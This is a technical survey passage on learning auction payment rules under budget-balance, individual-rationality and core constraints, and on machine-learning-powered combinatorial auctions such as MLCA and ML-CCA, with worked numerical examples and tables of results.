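Individual rationality sets a lower limit on each adjustment, and budget balance sets an upper limit on their sum. For the buyer at 8 and the owner at 5, both $m_i$ are 3, so each adjustment must be at least −3 and their sum at most −3. Adjustments of −1.5 each would satisfy both conditions. But the buyer's adjustment can depend only on the owner's report of 5, so the same adjustment must be individually rational for a buyer who values the item at 5.01 and adds only 0.01. It must therefore be at least −0.01. The owner's adjustment cannot be much below zero for the same reason, so the sum stays far above the −3 that budget balance requires.

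**Rebate networks.** Budget balance is easier to satisfy in an auction of public resources, because the VCG payments produce a surplus. Here $h_i$ is a rebate, and Manisha and colleagues use a network that computes each bidder's rebate from the other bidders' bids. The network uses the same weights for all bidders, so the rebate formula treats them alike. A bidder that wins nothing gets utility only from its rebate, so individual rationality requires rebates of zero or more. Budget balance requires the rebates to total at most the VCG revenue.

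Suppose three bidders bid 10, 8 and 4 for one item, so the winner pays 8. A simple rule gives each bidder a rebate equal to a third of the second-highest bid among the others. The rebates are 1.33, 1.33 and 2.67, which return 5.33 of the 8. If the lowest bid were 8 instead of 4, the rebates would total exactly 8, so a fraction above a third would sometimes cause a deficit. If the lowest bid were 0, the rule would return only a third of the revenue. With uniform values, it returns two thirds of the revenue on average.

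The table gives the share of VCG revenue that the networks returned when the items were identical and each bidder wanted one. The best possible share in the worst case comes from earlier theory.

| Bidders, items | Best possible in the worst case | Learned, worst case | Learned linear rule, on average | Learned nonlinear rule, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 1 | 0.333 | 0.336 | 0.668 | 0.835 |
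| 5, 2 | 0.454 | 0.460 | 0.802 | 0.897 |
| 6, 2 | 0.615 | 0.620 | 0.875 | 0.935 |
| 10, 1 | 0.982 | 0.985 | 0.996 | 0.995 |

The learned worst-case shares are slightly above the best that any rule meeting all the conditions can achieve, so either the penalties left small violations or the samples missed the worst cases. The large improvement from nonlinear rules also calls for some caution, because the loss function that Manisha and colleagues give for average performance penalizes deficits but not negative rebates. A share of 0.835 therefore does not show that every bidder would want to take part.

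*Exact Budget Balance via Payment-Rule Ambiguity* (2026) tries to return the whole surplus without training. Participants know several possible payment rules but not which one will apply. Payments under each rule sum to zero, but in standard single-item auctions, some rules generally violate ex post individual rationality.

**PVCG.** Cong, Weng and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal Procurement Auction for Cooperative Production of Virtual Products*, apply the same idea to paying suppliers. Their example is a group of companies that contribute data to train a shared AI model. Each producer reports its costs and how much it can contribute, and receives a VCG payment plus a learned adjustment. The training loss is the average of

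$$\sum_i \max\{0,\, -m_i - h_i\} + \max\Big\{0,\; \sum_i (m_i + h_i) - W\Big\}$$

Raising an adjustment can reduce the first part, which measures producers' losses, but it can increase the second, which measures the deficit.

Cong and colleagues also prove when the loss can be zero for all possible reports. Let $W_i^{\text{weak}}$ be the total value if producer *i* had the highest possible costs and the lowest possible capacity, with the others unchanged. Suitable adjustments exist exactly when

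$$\sum_i \left(W - W_i^{\text{weak}}\right) \le W$$

for every possible set of reports. This is the weakest-type idea that Prasad and colleagues use for auctions. It also shows how information about the traders could help in the earlier example. Suppose the auctioneer knows that the buyer's value is at least 7 and the owner's is at most 6. The weakest buyer would reduce the total value from 3 to 2, as would the weakest owner, so the left side is 2 and the condition holds. The adjustments can then be −2 each, so the buyer pays 7, the owner receives 6, and the auctioneer keeps 1.

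In the experiment by Cong and colleagues, the loss for ten producers fell to about zero within 40 training iterations. But this was an easy case, because their formula for the product's value has diminishing returns. The producers' marginal contributions therefore sum to no more than the product's total value, so the VCG payments already satisfy budget balance and individual rationality. The network could have succeeded by setting every adjustment to zero.

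Training is not always necessary in harder cases either. *Socially efficient mechanism on the minimum budget* (2024) gives a formula for the individually rational version of VCG that needs the smallest subsidy. If even that subsidy is positive, another requirement has to be relaxed. In *Mechanism Learning for Trading Networks*, Osogami, Wasserkrug and Shamash (2022) prove that for a broad class of trading networks, no mechanism can be truthful, efficient, individually rational and free of deficits in every case. They therefore learn mechanisms that are individually rational only in the interim sense and avoid a deficit only on average.

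### Learning prices over many trades

For one buyer and one owner, a fixed price that ignores both reports is truthful, individually rational and exactly balanced. Suehara and colleagues found that DoubleRegretNet learned something close to this for a single pair, with prices of about 0.5 wherever trade took place. Lunghi, Castiglioni and Marchesi (2025) point out in *Better Regret Rates in Bilateral Trade via Sublinear Budget Violation* that price-posting mechanisms are the only ones with all three properties if the traders' values can vary freely. However, these mechanisms miss some worthwhile trades.

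Researchers have therefore recently tried to learn good prices from a long series of trades. In each round, a new buyer and owner arrive, and the broker offers one price to the owner and another to the buyer. The broker usually learns only whether they accept. Researchers measure the broker's "regret", which is the value it loses over *T* rounds compared with the best single fixed price. This regret has nothing to do with misreporting.

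Requiring budget balance in every round makes learning very hard, because a tiny pricing error can stop half the trades. Suppose half the pairs have an owner who values the item at 0 and a buyer who values it at 6, and the other half have an owner at 6 and a buyer at 10. At a price of 6, everyone trades. At 5.99 the second group's owners refuse, and at 6.01 the first group's buyers refuse. A broker who pays owners 6.01 and charges buyers 5.99 gets every trade but loses 0.02 on each. If values can follow any sequence, no algorithm that avoids a loss in every round can guarantee that its average shortfall per round goes to zero, even if it sees the true values afterwards.

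Learning becomes possible if the broker only has to avoid an overall loss across all $T$ rounds, a condition called global budget balance. The broker can then use profits from some rounds to subsidize others. Bernasconi and colleagues showed in 2024 that the total shortfall need only grow like $T^{3/4}$, apart from logarithmic factors. Chen, Jin and colleagues proved in *Tight Regret Bounds for Fixed-Price Bilateral Trade* (2025) that no algorithm can improve on this rate in general, but that $T^{2/3}$ is possible when the buyer's and owner's values are independent. *Online Two-Sided Markets* (2025) extends the problem to one seller and several buyers. *Regret Minimization in Bilateral Trade With Perturbed Markets* (2026) argues for a stricter benchmark, the best fixed lottery over prices that balances the budget on average.

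Lunghi and colleagues also work out what the broker gains from an outside subsidy. If the total deficit may grow like $T^{\beta}$, with β between 3/4 and 6/7, the best possible shortfall grows like $T^{1-\beta/3}$. Raising β improves the growth rate only within this range. Over a million rounds, with values between 0 and 1 and ignoring constant and logarithmic factors, a subsidy of about 139,000 would cut the shortfall from about 32,000 to 19,000, with most of the subsidy going to the traders.

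## Why are core constraints the hardest to impose on learned payments?

Unlike individual rationality and budget balance, the core sets a separate limit for every group of winners, and finding each limit means solving an optimization problem. The core also requires an efficient allocation, which no choice of payments can produce. It also conflicts with truthfulness in auctions like the running example.

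Perhaps for these reasons, nobody seems to have trained an auction's payment network under the full set of core conditions. Two searches of the preprint server arXiv on 6 December 2026 found none, though they did not cover work published only elsewhere. Pham and colleagues, whose networks handle bundle bids, impose no core condition. The closest evidence comes from related problems, such as dividing the proceeds of a joint venture or matching workers with firms.

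### More coalitions than anyone can check

Twenty bidders form 1,048,576 sets, counting the empty one, and each set has its own core condition. A designer who cannot check them all for every training auction can check a random sample, but the sample will probably miss the violation when very few coalitions block. Suppose G bids 30 for 19 items together, and each of the 19 other bidders offers 1 for a different one of those items. G wins and must pay at least 19 in the core. If a network charges 18.5, all 19 losers together could offer the seller more, but any 18 of them could not, so exactly one set of bidders blocks. A sample of 1,000 random sets has about a 0.1% chance of including it. The shortfall of 0.5, averaged over all the sets, is about 0.0000005, so a penalty on the average would barely reflect it.

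Blocking coalitions can also be common. Suppose 17 bidders join the running example, each winning an item that nobody else wants. Under VCG, G and the seller still block, and so does any group that adds some of the newcomers to them. One set in eight now blocks, so a sample of 50 sets would almost certainly include a blocking one. The designer does not know in advance whether the bids will make blocking coalitions common or rare.

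Grouping the conditions by winners shortens the list. Losers pay nothing, so adding a loser to a coalition leaves the payments in its condition unchanged and cannot lower the bound. We therefore need only the coalitions that contain every loser, which leaves one condition for each subset of the winners. An auction with 20 bidders and six winners has 64 conditions, and the auction with 19 losers has only two, but an auction with 20 winners still has more than a million.

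Constraint generation avoids the list by searching for the coalition that could offer the seller the most. In the auction with 19 losers, it finds the blocking coalition immediately. The same search gives a sensible core penalty. If $z(p)$ is the most any coalition could offer the seller when the payments are $p$, the penalty is

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\max\Big\{0,\; z(p) - \sum_i p_i\Big\}\Big]$$

This takes the largest complaint of any coalition in each auction, then averages over auctions. It is 0.5 for the price of 18.5 and 3 for the VCG payments in the running example.

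### What sampled coalitions can guarantee

Researchers outside auction design often have to rely on samples, because they cannot find out what every group is worth. *Learning Cooperative Games* (2015) introduced a weaker version of the core for this situation, in which a random coalition is likely, but not certain, to be satisfied. Balkanski, Syed and Vassilvitskii (2017), in *Statistical Cost Sharing*, showed how to achieve it in any game whose core is not empty. Their method draws *m* coalitions at random and solves a linear program to find a division that satisfies all of them. With probability at least 1 − Δ, that division also satisfies a share 1 − δ of all coalitions drawn from the same distribution, provided *m* is of order

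$$\frac{n + \log(1/\Delta)}{\delta^2}$$

The sample can be small because a division among *n* players has only *n* numbers to adjust, so it is unlikely to satisfy a large sample by luck. But the guarantee does little to rule out a single blocking coalition. To cover every possible coalition among 20 players, δ would have to be below one in a million. The formula would then require more than 20 trillion samples, before constant factors, even though there are only about a million coalitions.

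Balkanski and colleagues also prove that no method based on random samples can satisfy every coalition in general, even approximately. Their proof uses a cost-sharing game, where the core condition is that no group pays more than it would cost to serve that group alone. Suppose 100,000 people fall into ten groups of 10,000. Each person costs 1 to serve, but the total cost of serving one of the groups is capped at 5,500. A random coalition contains about 5,000 members of each group and almost never as many as 5,500, so the samples do not reveal which group is capped. Serving everyone costs 95,500, so any division charges some group at least 9,550. If that is the capped group, it pays 74% more than it would alone. With more groups and a cap closer to half the group's size, the overcharge approaches 100%.

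Gemp, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Approximating the Core via Iterative Coalition Sampling*, replace the linear program with a series of small corrections. Their simplest algorithm starts from an equal division and takes the coalitions in turn:

1. Compute the coalition's deficit *d*, the amount by which its value exceeds what its members receive.
2. If *d* is positive, divide it equally among the members and add it to their shares.
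3. Adjust everyone's shares so that none is negative and they again add up to the total.

If the core is not empty, this converges to a core outcome, but only by cycling through every coalition. A second version uses random batches, and its expected violations shrink in proportion to $T^{-1/4}$ after *T* steps, so reducing them tenfold takes 10,000 times as many steps.

A third version also tries to minimize the largest coalition deficit when the core is empty. Gemp and colleagues tested it on 2,500 voting games with 100 players, in which a coalition is worth 1 if its members' votes reach a quota and 0 otherwise. They compared it with a linear program based on 500 to 16,000 sampled coalitions. Given the same computing time, the new algorithm usually left smaller deficits, although the linear program sometimes did better when the quota was near half of the expected total weight. They measured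 deficits on only 50,000 sampled coalitions out of about 10^30, so the largest deficits could be greater than those they found.

The correction step is more useful for auctions than the sampling, because an auctioneer has all the bids and can search for the worst coalition instead of waiting for it to turn up in a sample. But the step has to be changed so that it moves only the winners' payments and keeps the losers' utilities at zero. Without that change, if the algorithm starts from the VCG utilities in the running example and corrects the deficit of 3 for the seller and G, G ends up with a share of 0.75 even though it wins nothing.

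*In-Context Credit Assignment via the Core* (Harris, Prasad and Trockman, 2026) combines sampling with constraint generation to divide the credit for an AI-generated answer among the web pages it draws on. A coalition of pages is worth 1 if a language model can answer the question from those pages alone and 0 otherwise, and finding each value takes two calls to the model. For questions with 32 pages, the baseline sampled up to 4,096 coalitions and then solved a linear program. Constraint generation with random batches left similar or smaller deficits with 3 to 17 times fewer calls. Using the language model to pick out coalitions that might be underpaid reduced the median to between 64 and 145 calls, but often left larger deficits.

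Harris and colleagues exclude the worst 1% of their test coalitions when they measure the deficit, because a single mistake by the language model can look like a total loss. An auctioneer could not reasonably do the same, since 1% of a million coalitions is 10,000 possible complaints.

They also show that a few wrong values can change the answer completely. Suppose there are 20 creators, and a coalition is worth 1 if it includes all of the first ten. Sharing the whole value among those ten satisfies every coalition. Now suppose an estimate also gives a value of 1 to coalitions that include all of the last ten. (The paper's printed formula has "and" where its result requires "or".) The estimate is wrong for only 0.1% of coalitions, but two separate groups are each owed the whole value, so at least one must fall short by half or more. A network that predicted the core bounds of an auction could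 be right about 99.9% of coalitions and still lead to badly wrong payments.

### The cost of each bound

Predicting the core bounds would avoid having to solve a winner determination problem for each one. Pham and colleagues trained on 640,000 sets of values. Computing VCG-nearest payments for that many auctions of the size Prasad and colleagues simulated would take at least 12 days on one machine, at about 1.7 seconds per auction. Pham and colleagues avoided this much computation because their auctions were much smaller and they did not need core bounds.

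A designer can store the bounds and reuse them as training changes the network, because they depend on the bids and the allocation but not on the payments. Reducing regret takes away much of this benefit, because it involves searching for misreports, and each new misreport requires another solution if a solver chooses the allocation. Pham and colleagues refined their trial misreports for 50 steps in each update and for 1,000 steps when they tested the trained networks. The solver also provides no useful gradient to guide the search, because a small change in a bid usually doesn't change the allocation.

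An approach that takes less computation is to compute core payments once for each training auction and train a network to predict them. Cornelisse, Rood and colleagues (2022) did this for voting games in *Neural Payoff Machines*, using 5,000 games of each size from 4 to 20 players. They trained networks to predict Shapley values and least-core payoffs, which minimize the largest deficit of any coalition. On new games, with payoffs totalling 1, the average error per player was 0.030 for the least core and 0.018 for the Shapley value. Errors were large near quotas where a slight change altered which coalitions could win, because the correct payoffs jump there. Auction payments also jump when a small change in a bid changes the winners.

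Even small copying errors can put payments outside the core, because minimum-revenue core points lie on its edge. The VCG-nearest payments of 4.5 and 5.5 add to exactly 10. If a network's errors are as likely to be negative as positive, the total will fall below 10 about half the time. Aiming for 10.2 would leave a margin for error but increase regret. If L1 and L2 together bid only 10.1, individual rationality rules out a total of 10.2.

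### An inefficient allocation has no core payments

If the network chooses an allocation whose total value *V* is less than $w(N)$, the value of the best allocation, no payments can put the outcome in the core. The seller receives whatever the bidders pay, so the utilities of the seller and all the bidders add up to *V*. The core requires them to add up to $w(N)$, since otherwise everyone together could do better.

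The core condition for the set of all bidders makes the same point. No bidder is outside this set, so no payments appear on the left-hand side, and the condition becomes

$$0 \;\ge\; w(N) - V$$

*The Cost of Simple Bidding in Combinatorial Auctions* (2020) includes efficiency in its definition of the core of the reported values. *Bidder Feedback in First-Price Auctions for Video Advertising* (2025) requires the participants' utilities to add up to the value of the optimal allocation.

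Suppose a network gives both items to G with probability 0.1 and otherwise gives A to L1 and B to L2. The expected value is 0.9 × 13 + 0.1 × 10 = 12.7, which is 0.3 below the maximum of 13 whatever the network charges. Some payments satisfy the core constraints when L1 and L2 win, but when G wins, the allocation creates 3 less value than it could, and no payments can make up the difference.

Networks like those of Pham and colleagues always leave some chance of an inefficient allocation because they calculate probabilities with softmax, a function that gives every option a probability above zero. Adjusting a setting called the temperature can concentrate nearly all the probability on one option, but not all of it.

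Training for revenue makes the problem worse, because a seller can often earn more by sometimes refusing to sell. If a single bidder's value for an item is uniform between 0 and 10, the best fixed price is 5, and the item goes unsold half the time. When the bidder's value is 4, the bidder and the seller would both gain by trading at 2, so together they block the no-sale outcome.

The remedy is to compute the efficient allocation with an ordinary solver and train only the payments. The seller then can't earn extra revenue by withholding items, and the auctioneer has to solve the winner determination problem in every auction.

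### Two penalties that cannot both be zero

When the VCG payments lie outside the core, no payment rule for an efficient allocation can be both truthful and in the core. If a payment network is trained with one penalty for core violations and another for regret, at least one penalty must therefore stay positive in such auctions.

The running example shows how much must remain. Suppose the rule is individually rational and the winners pay $p_1$ and $p_2$. Each winner could still win by bidding just above its VCG payment, so their regrets are at least $p_1 - 3$ and $p_2 - 4$. The core shortfall is at least $10 - p_1 - p_2$. The three bounds add up to

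$$(p_1 - 3) + (p_2 - 4) + (10 - p_1 - p_2) = 3$$

The payments cancel, so training cannot reduce the sum of total regret and the core shortfall below 3. The table compares four rules, including one that charges halfway between the VCG and VCG-nearest payments.

| Rule | L1 and L2 pay | Core shortfall | Total regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCG | 3, 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Halfway | 3.75, 4.75 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| VCG-nearest | 4.5, 5.5 | 0 | 3 |
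| Pay-as-bid | 6, 7 | 0 | 6 |

If the training objective is a weighted sum of shortfall and regret, the relative weights determine whether it favours the first row or the third. Squaring the two terms favours an outcome in between, which is neither truthful nor in the core. RegretNet's training method raises the weight on a constraint for as long as violations remain, so here it would raise both weights indefinitely. The designer has to choose which requirement to enforce and which only to improve.

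The nearest experiment to this has no payments at all. Ravindranath, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Learning for Two-Sided Matching*, trained networks to match four workers with four firms. A matching is stable if no worker and firm would both prefer each other to the partners they have. No procedure can always be both stable and truthful for the two sides. The networks minimized

$$\lambda \times \text{instability} + (1-\lambda) \times \text{regret}$$

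for different values of λ between 0 and 1. Individual rationality was built in, because the networks gave unacceptable matches a probability of zero.

At λ = 0, the networks had almost no regret but were far from stable. At high λ, they came close to deferred acceptance, the standard stable procedure. At intermediate λ, when preferences were not strongly correlated, they had much less regret than deferred acceptance and were only slightly less stable.

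Training with penalties can therefore find useful compromises, but this problem was much easier than a combinatorial auction. Only pairs could block, so there were 16 possible blocking coalitions, and checking each one meant comparing a few preferences. Ravindranath and colleagues could also try every possible misreport, a step they name as the main obstacle to larger markets.

### Violations in a single auction

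Training reduces the average violation over many auctions, but a losing coalition will object to the result of its own auction, and a government that sells a spectrum licence only once has to defend that result. An average core shortfall of 0.003 could mean that payments fall short by 3 in one auction in 1,000, as VCG payments do in the running example, and meet the core constraints in the other 999.

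As with budget deficits, a small average violation limits how often large violations occur. Balkanski and colleagues use this to bound how many coalitions have a large violation when the average over coalitions is small. Applied to auctions, an average shortfall of 0.003 means that at most 3% of auctions fall short by 0.1 or more. To guarantee a share of at most one in a million, the average would have to be 0.0000001. Even then, the bound covers only bids like those in the training data. An and Du warn that constraints imposed through penalties "may fail silently", and one cannot tell from a payment of 4.4 alone that some coalition could have offered more.

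*Learning the Expected Core of Strictly Convex Stochastic Cooperative Games* (Tran, Ta and colleagues, 2024) studies games in which a group's value varies at random, and looks for a division that has to satisfy each group only on average. This requirement would be too weak for an auction. If L1 and L2 paid 7 in total in half of all auctions and 13 in the other half, their payments would match G's bid of 10 on average, but G would have a valid complaint whenever they paid 7.

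Even this weaker goal cannot always be met. Tran and colleagues prove that if the core has no width in some direction, no method can be sure of finding a point in it from finitely many noisy observations. Auctions with a loser like G have such a core, because G's utility must be exactly zero. Their method needs only a moderate number of observations, but it requires every player to add more value to a larger group than to a smaller one. G violates this condition, because it adds 10 to the seller alone and nothing once L1 and L2 have joined. These results matter for a designer who estimates values from noisy past data, but not for an auctioneer who already has the bids.

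### Projecting the payments onto the core

An auctioneer can correct the network's payments in each auction before charging anyone. If the network proposes payments $q$, projection replaces them with the nearest payments in the core:

$$\min_p \sum_i (p_i - q_i)^2 \quad \text{subject to } p \text{ being in the core}$$

Suppose the network charges L1 4.4 and L2 5.4 in the running example. The total of 9.8 is 0.2 below G's bid, and no other condition fails. The nearest core point adds 0.1 to each payment, so L1 pays 4.5 and L2 pays 5.5. Gemp and colleagues make the same correction for a single coalition, but here it is applied to the payments of the winners outside the coalition. If several conditions fail, the auctioneer has to find them by constraint generation and satisfy them together.

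Projection puts the payments exactly in the core for every set of bids, but it requires solving the hard winner determination problem again. In the example, the auctioneer solves it once to choose the winners, once to find that G blocks, and once to confirm that nobody blocks the corrected payments. VCG-nearest solves it five times because it also needs the VCG payments. A well-trained network might save more rounds in larger auctions, but even payments that are already in the core need the final check.

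Projection also changes the incentives. If the network had learned the VCG payments exactly, no bidder could gain by misreporting. But projection turns those payments into the VCG-nearest payments, under which L1 can make a small cut in its bid and lower its payment by half that amount. Low regret before projection therefore does not imply low regret afterwards.

To control regret, the designer has to include the projection in training and test misreports against the corrected payments. This is possible because small changes in $q$ usually produce proportional changes in $p$, but it takes a lot of computation because every trial misreport needs its own projection. With three bidders and 50 steps each, one training auction requires 150 projections per update.

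After projection, the network has much less left to decide. When the joint condition binds and neither winner reaches its bid,

$$p_1 = \frac{10 + q_1 - q_2}{2}, \qquad p_2 = \frac{10 - q_1 + q_2}{2}$$

Only the difference between the proposed payments matters. Proposals of (4.4, 5.4), (3, 4) and (2, 3) all lead to 4.5 and 5.5. The network chooses a point between (3, 7) and (6, 4), which determines how L1 and L2 share their surplus of 3. But if it proposes 5 and 6, the total of 11 is already in the core, and projection does not change the payments. A designer who wants the lowest core revenue can project onto the minimum-revenue core instead, which again gives 4.5 and 5.5.

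A designer could also avoid projection by computing a few core points with known rules and training the network to choose weights for them. The core conditions are linear, so any weighted average of core points is also in the core. For example, equal weights on VCG-nearest and the proxy rule give payments of 4.75 and 5.25.

In all these designs, the network only selects among core points, as a reference point does in VCG-nearest. That choice can still matter, since Ausubel and Baranov found 28% more revenue under the proxy rule than under VCG-nearest when the local bidders always had the same value. *Exploring Leximin Principle for Fair Core-Selecting Combinatorial Auctions* cites two studies that made the choice without a network, designing core rules by approximating how bidders would behave in equilibrium. When the VCG payments are already in the core, they are the only minimum-revenue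 point, so a network restricted to minimum revenue can only select them.

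## Can learning be used without letting the model set the payments?

A model can help run an auction while a classical formula computes the payments. The auctioneer might use the model to decide which bundles to ask bidders about, to choose a payment formula before the auction, or to estimate how low each bidder's values could be. The first two uses preserve individual rationality and budget balance for every set of bids, however bad the model is. The third can still overcharge a winner, because the model's estimate enters the formula.

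### Choosing which bundles to ask about

Canada's 2014 spectrum auction offered 98 licences, which form 2^98 possible bundles. Each bidder could bid on at most 500 bundles, and several reached that limit. Noam Nisan and Ilya Segal proved that any auction that guarantees efficiency for arbitrary values must, in the worst case, have bidders report an amount of information that grows exponentially with the number of items. In practice, an auctioneer can ask only a limited number of questions and has to focus them on the bundles that matter most.

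Many spectrum regulators use the combinatorial clock auction. In its first phase, the auctioneer announces a price for each item, bidders name the bundle they want at those prices, and the auctioneer raises the price of any item with too much demand. In the second phase, bidders submit a limited number of bids on bundles of their choice. Brero, Lubin and Seuken (2021), in *Machine Learning-powered Iterative Combinatorial Auctions*, cite experiments in which bidders concentrated on a few bundles they had picked beforehand, so the auctions lost 4% to 11% of the possible value.

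Their own auction, MLCA, uses a model to choose the questions:

1. Ask each bidder for its value for some random bundles, about 50 in their tests.
2. Train a separate model on each bidder's answers to predict its value for every other bundle.
3. Find the allocation with the highest predicted total, and ask each bidder for its value for the bundle it would get. If a bidder has already answered that question, find the best allocation that gives it a new bundle and ask about that one.
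4. Repeat step 3 with each bidder left out in turn, using only the other bidders' answers and models. Then return to step 2, until the bidders reach the question limit.
5. Find the best allocation among the bundles that bidders have reported on, and compute VCG payments from the same reports.

The simplest model is linear regression. If a bidder reports a value of 1 for item A and 10 for A and B together, it predicts 9 for B. A linear model cannot represent complements, so Brero and colleagues mainly use a quadratic model, which can also give each pair of items an extra value. More flexible models can represent any values, but finding the best allocation under their predictions often took longer than the one-minute limit. In one set of tests, the quadratic model therefore led to better allocations than a flexible model that predicted values more accurately.

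Step 4 matters mainly for the payments. In the running example, L1 pays 3 under VCG because G would pay 10 for the pair. If the auctioneer had asked G only about single items, which are worth nothing to it, L1 and L2 would pay nothing. The best allocation without L1 gives the pair to G, so a good model leads the auctioneer to ask G about the pair.

### Guarantees that do not depend on the model

MLCA is individually rational and never runs a deficit, because the usual VCG proofs still work when only reported bundles count and winning nothing has a reported value of 0. No bidder pays more than its reported value for the bundle it wins, because step 5 could have given it nothing and given the others their best allocation without it. No payment is negative, because the others could still have their current bundles if that bidder were absent. Neither proof depends on the model, so both guarantees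 hold even if poor predictions lead MLCA to waste questions.

The proof would fail if the auctioneer filled gaps in the reports with predictions. Suppose the auctioneer has never asked G about the pair, but the model predicts that G values it at 14. If the auctioneer used this prediction to compute L1's payment, L1 would pay 14 − 7 = 7 for an item it values at 6.

An auctioneer can replace the VCG formula in step 5 with a core rule such as VCG-nearest. The payments are then in the core of the values bidders have reported, but this core can allow much lower payments than the core of their full values. For example, if G has reported values only for single items, payments of zero are in the core of the reported values.

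Leaving out one bidder at a time doesn't always reveal the missing bundle. Suppose three winners offer 6 each for A, B and C, and a loser would pay 10 for all three. Under the full values, the core requires the winners to pay at least 10 in total. But if any one of them leaves, the other two still offer 12, so the best allocation never includes the loser's bundle. The auctioneer would ask about it only when looking for a bundle the loser has not yet valued, and might reach the question limit first. Brero and colleagues also let bidders volunteer a few bids at the start, so the loser could protect itself by bidding on the bundle then.

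Efficiency does depend on the model. Suppose each bidder's model is wrong by at most $\delta_1$ on the allocation it helps select and by at most $\delta_2$ on the truly efficient one. With $n$ honest bidders and a best possible value of $V^*$, the share of value lost is at most

$$\frac{n(\delta_1 + \delta_2)}{V^*}$$

The selected allocation has the highest predicted total, so it can be worse than the efficient one only because of prediction errors. The allocation from Step 5 is then at least as good as any the auctioneer has asked about. In the running example, errors of up to 0.5 for each of the three bidders give a bound of 3/13, or 23%, on the loss. An auctioneer cannot calculate the bound during a sale, because that requires knowing the true values.

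### Intervals instead of exact values

A company may need a multi-year business plan and board approval before it can put an exact value on a set of licences. *iMLCA* (Lubin, Seuken and colleagues, 2020) lets bidders report a lower and an upper bound instead. The auctioneer asks them to narrow the intervals that matter for finding the best allocation, and computes the allocation and payments from the lower bounds. An honest lower bound is never above the true value, so honest bidders never pay more than their true value, and the no-deficit proof still applies.

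The drawback is lower revenue. Suppose L1 and L2 have narrowed their intervals to almost exactly 6 and 7, while G has said only that the pair is worth between 8 and 12. L1 and L2 must win, because their combined value of 13 exceeds G's maximum of 12. But the VCG payments are now 8 − 7 = 1 and 8 − 6 = 2, and VCG-nearest charges only 8 in total, even though everyone has been honest and G would have paid 10.

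The table compares the three auctions in simulations with honest bidders. One simulation has 18 licences arranged in circles, another has 18 on a grid, and the third has 98 and imitates the Canadian auction. Revenue is given as a share of the highest possible total value. Each auction could ask a bidder up to 100 questions in the circles simulation and up to 500 in the other two.

| Licences | Auction | Efficiency | Revenue, VCG payments | Revenue, VCG-nearest payments |
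|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 in circles | Clock auction | 100.0% | 68.1% | 73.1% |
| 18 in circles | MLCA | 100.0% | 68.4% | 72.4% |
| 18 in circles | iMLCA | 100.0% | 58.5% | 63.1% |
| 18 on a grid | Clock auction | 99.9% | 82.3% | 86.4% |
| 18 on a grid | MLCA | 99.6% | 80.9% | 84.5% |
| 18 on a grid | iMLCA | 99.6% | 74.4% | 78.7% |
| 98, as in Canada | Clock auction | 94.2% | 30.0% | 34.5% |
| 98, as in Canada | MLCA | 96.4% | 40.5% | 40.7% |
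| 98, as in Canada | iMLCA | 96.2% | 23.8% | 25.1% |

MLCA does best in the largest auction, where 500 bids fall far short of describing a bidder's values. On the grid, most bidders want few bundles, and the clock auction is slightly ahead. The clock auction's results assume that in the second phase, bidders report their true values for the bundles that would be most profitable at the final prices. Without a second phase, its efficiency on the grid was only 82.4%.

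In the largest auction, MLCA and iMLCA are about equally efficient, but VCG-nearest payments collect 40.7% of the possible value in MLCA and only 25.1% in iMLCA. Both sets of payments are in the core defined by the bidders' reports. Lubin and colleagues explain that their rules for narrowing intervals concentrate on the winning allocation, so the intervals on the bids that set the payments stay wide. The average interval's width was 55% of its upper bound at the start of the auction and still 41% to 48% at the end.

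### Weaker incentives than in full VCG

VCG is truthful because a bidder cannot change the best total the others could reach without it. In MLCA, a bidder might change that total by influencing which questions the others get. L1 would gain if its answers led the auctioneer never to ask G about the pair. Step 4 makes this difficult because it does not use L1's answers. But those answers still affect the questions in step 3, and so the data used to train the other bidders' models.

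A bidder could also try to influence its own questions. In an example from Brero and colleagues, a bidder values A at 2 and B at 1.1, but the auctioneer has asked it only about B. If the bidder reports 0.9 for B, the auctioneer asks it about A. The bidder could have achieved the same thing honestly by volunteering a bid on A at the start.

They prove that honesty is best for each bidder, provided the others are honest, under two assumptions. A bidder's reports must not affect the highest total value that the other bidders report for an allocation that excludes it, and the auction must find the efficient allocation when everyone is honest. The second assumption fails in the largest simulation, where efficiency was 96.4%. The proof also relies on VCG payments. Under a core payment rule, a winner can also have the usual reason to bid below its true value.

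Brero and colleagues tested one kind of manipulation, in which a bidder exaggerates its values for bundles it will not win in order to disrupt the others' bids. Even with information about its rivals that no real bidder would have, the bidder made no statistically significant gain. But in the largest auction, a national bidder's average utility was 1,859 when it bid honestly, with a standard error of about 95, so the test could have missed a gain of several percent.

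### Combining prices and values

*Machine Learning-Powered Combinatorial Clock Auction* (Soumalias, Weissteiner and colleagues, 2023) returns to asking bidders what they would buy at given prices, which they find easier than valuing a bundle. Its auction, ML-CCA, trains a network for each bidder to reproduce that bidder's choices. It then searches for prices at which predicted demand equals supply, raising an item's price when predicted demand exceeds supply and lowering it when demand falls short. If L1 chooses A at a price of 4, the auctioneer learns that A is worth at least 4 to L1 and treats this as a bid of 4. Soumalias and colleagues leave the payment rule open and assume that bidders answer honestly.

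*Prices, Bids, Values* (Soumalias, Heiss and colleagues, 2024) proves that in some auctions, price questions alone cannot raise efficiency much above 50%, however many the auctioneer asks. In the paper's own auction, MLHCA, the auctioneer asks 40 price questions and then up to 60 value questions.

The switch can lower efficiency, because an exact value for one bundle can outweigh correct but low bounds on others. Suppose L1 and L2 have chosen their items at prices of 4 and 5, so the auctioneer credits them with 9 in total. If the auctioneer then asks G to value the pair and hears 10, G wins, and the value of the allocation falls from 13 to 10. MLHCA avoids this by first asking every bidder for its value for the bundle it would currently win. In the simulation of the Canadian auction, leaving out this step reduced efficiency by 7.3 percentage points when the value questions began.

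After 100 questions per bidder in that simulation, MLHCA lost 4.8% of the possible value. ML-CCA lost 6.9%, the clock auction 7.5%, and an auction that used only value questions 7.8%. The real sale raised $5.27 billion, so two percentage points would be worth more than $100 million. On the grid, MLHCA lost 0.04% and ML-CCA 8.4%.

These auctions can use VCG or VCG-nearest payments, but answers to price questions understate losing bids, as loose intervals do. If G last chose the pair when it cost 8, and the auctioneer never asks for G's exact value for the pair, the core of the reports requires the winners to pay only 8 in total.

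*Accelerated Preference Elicitation with LLM-Based Proxies* (2025) has bidders describe what they want in ordinary language, and language models help infer their values from the descriptions. If the auctioneer used the inferred values as bids, individual rationality would hold only for those values, and a proxy that overestimated L1's value for A could make L1 pay more than A is worth to it. *Portfolio Preference Elicitation in Institutional Crossing Markets* (2026) considers similar questions for financial trading, where a trader's answer can reveal its plans before the trade.

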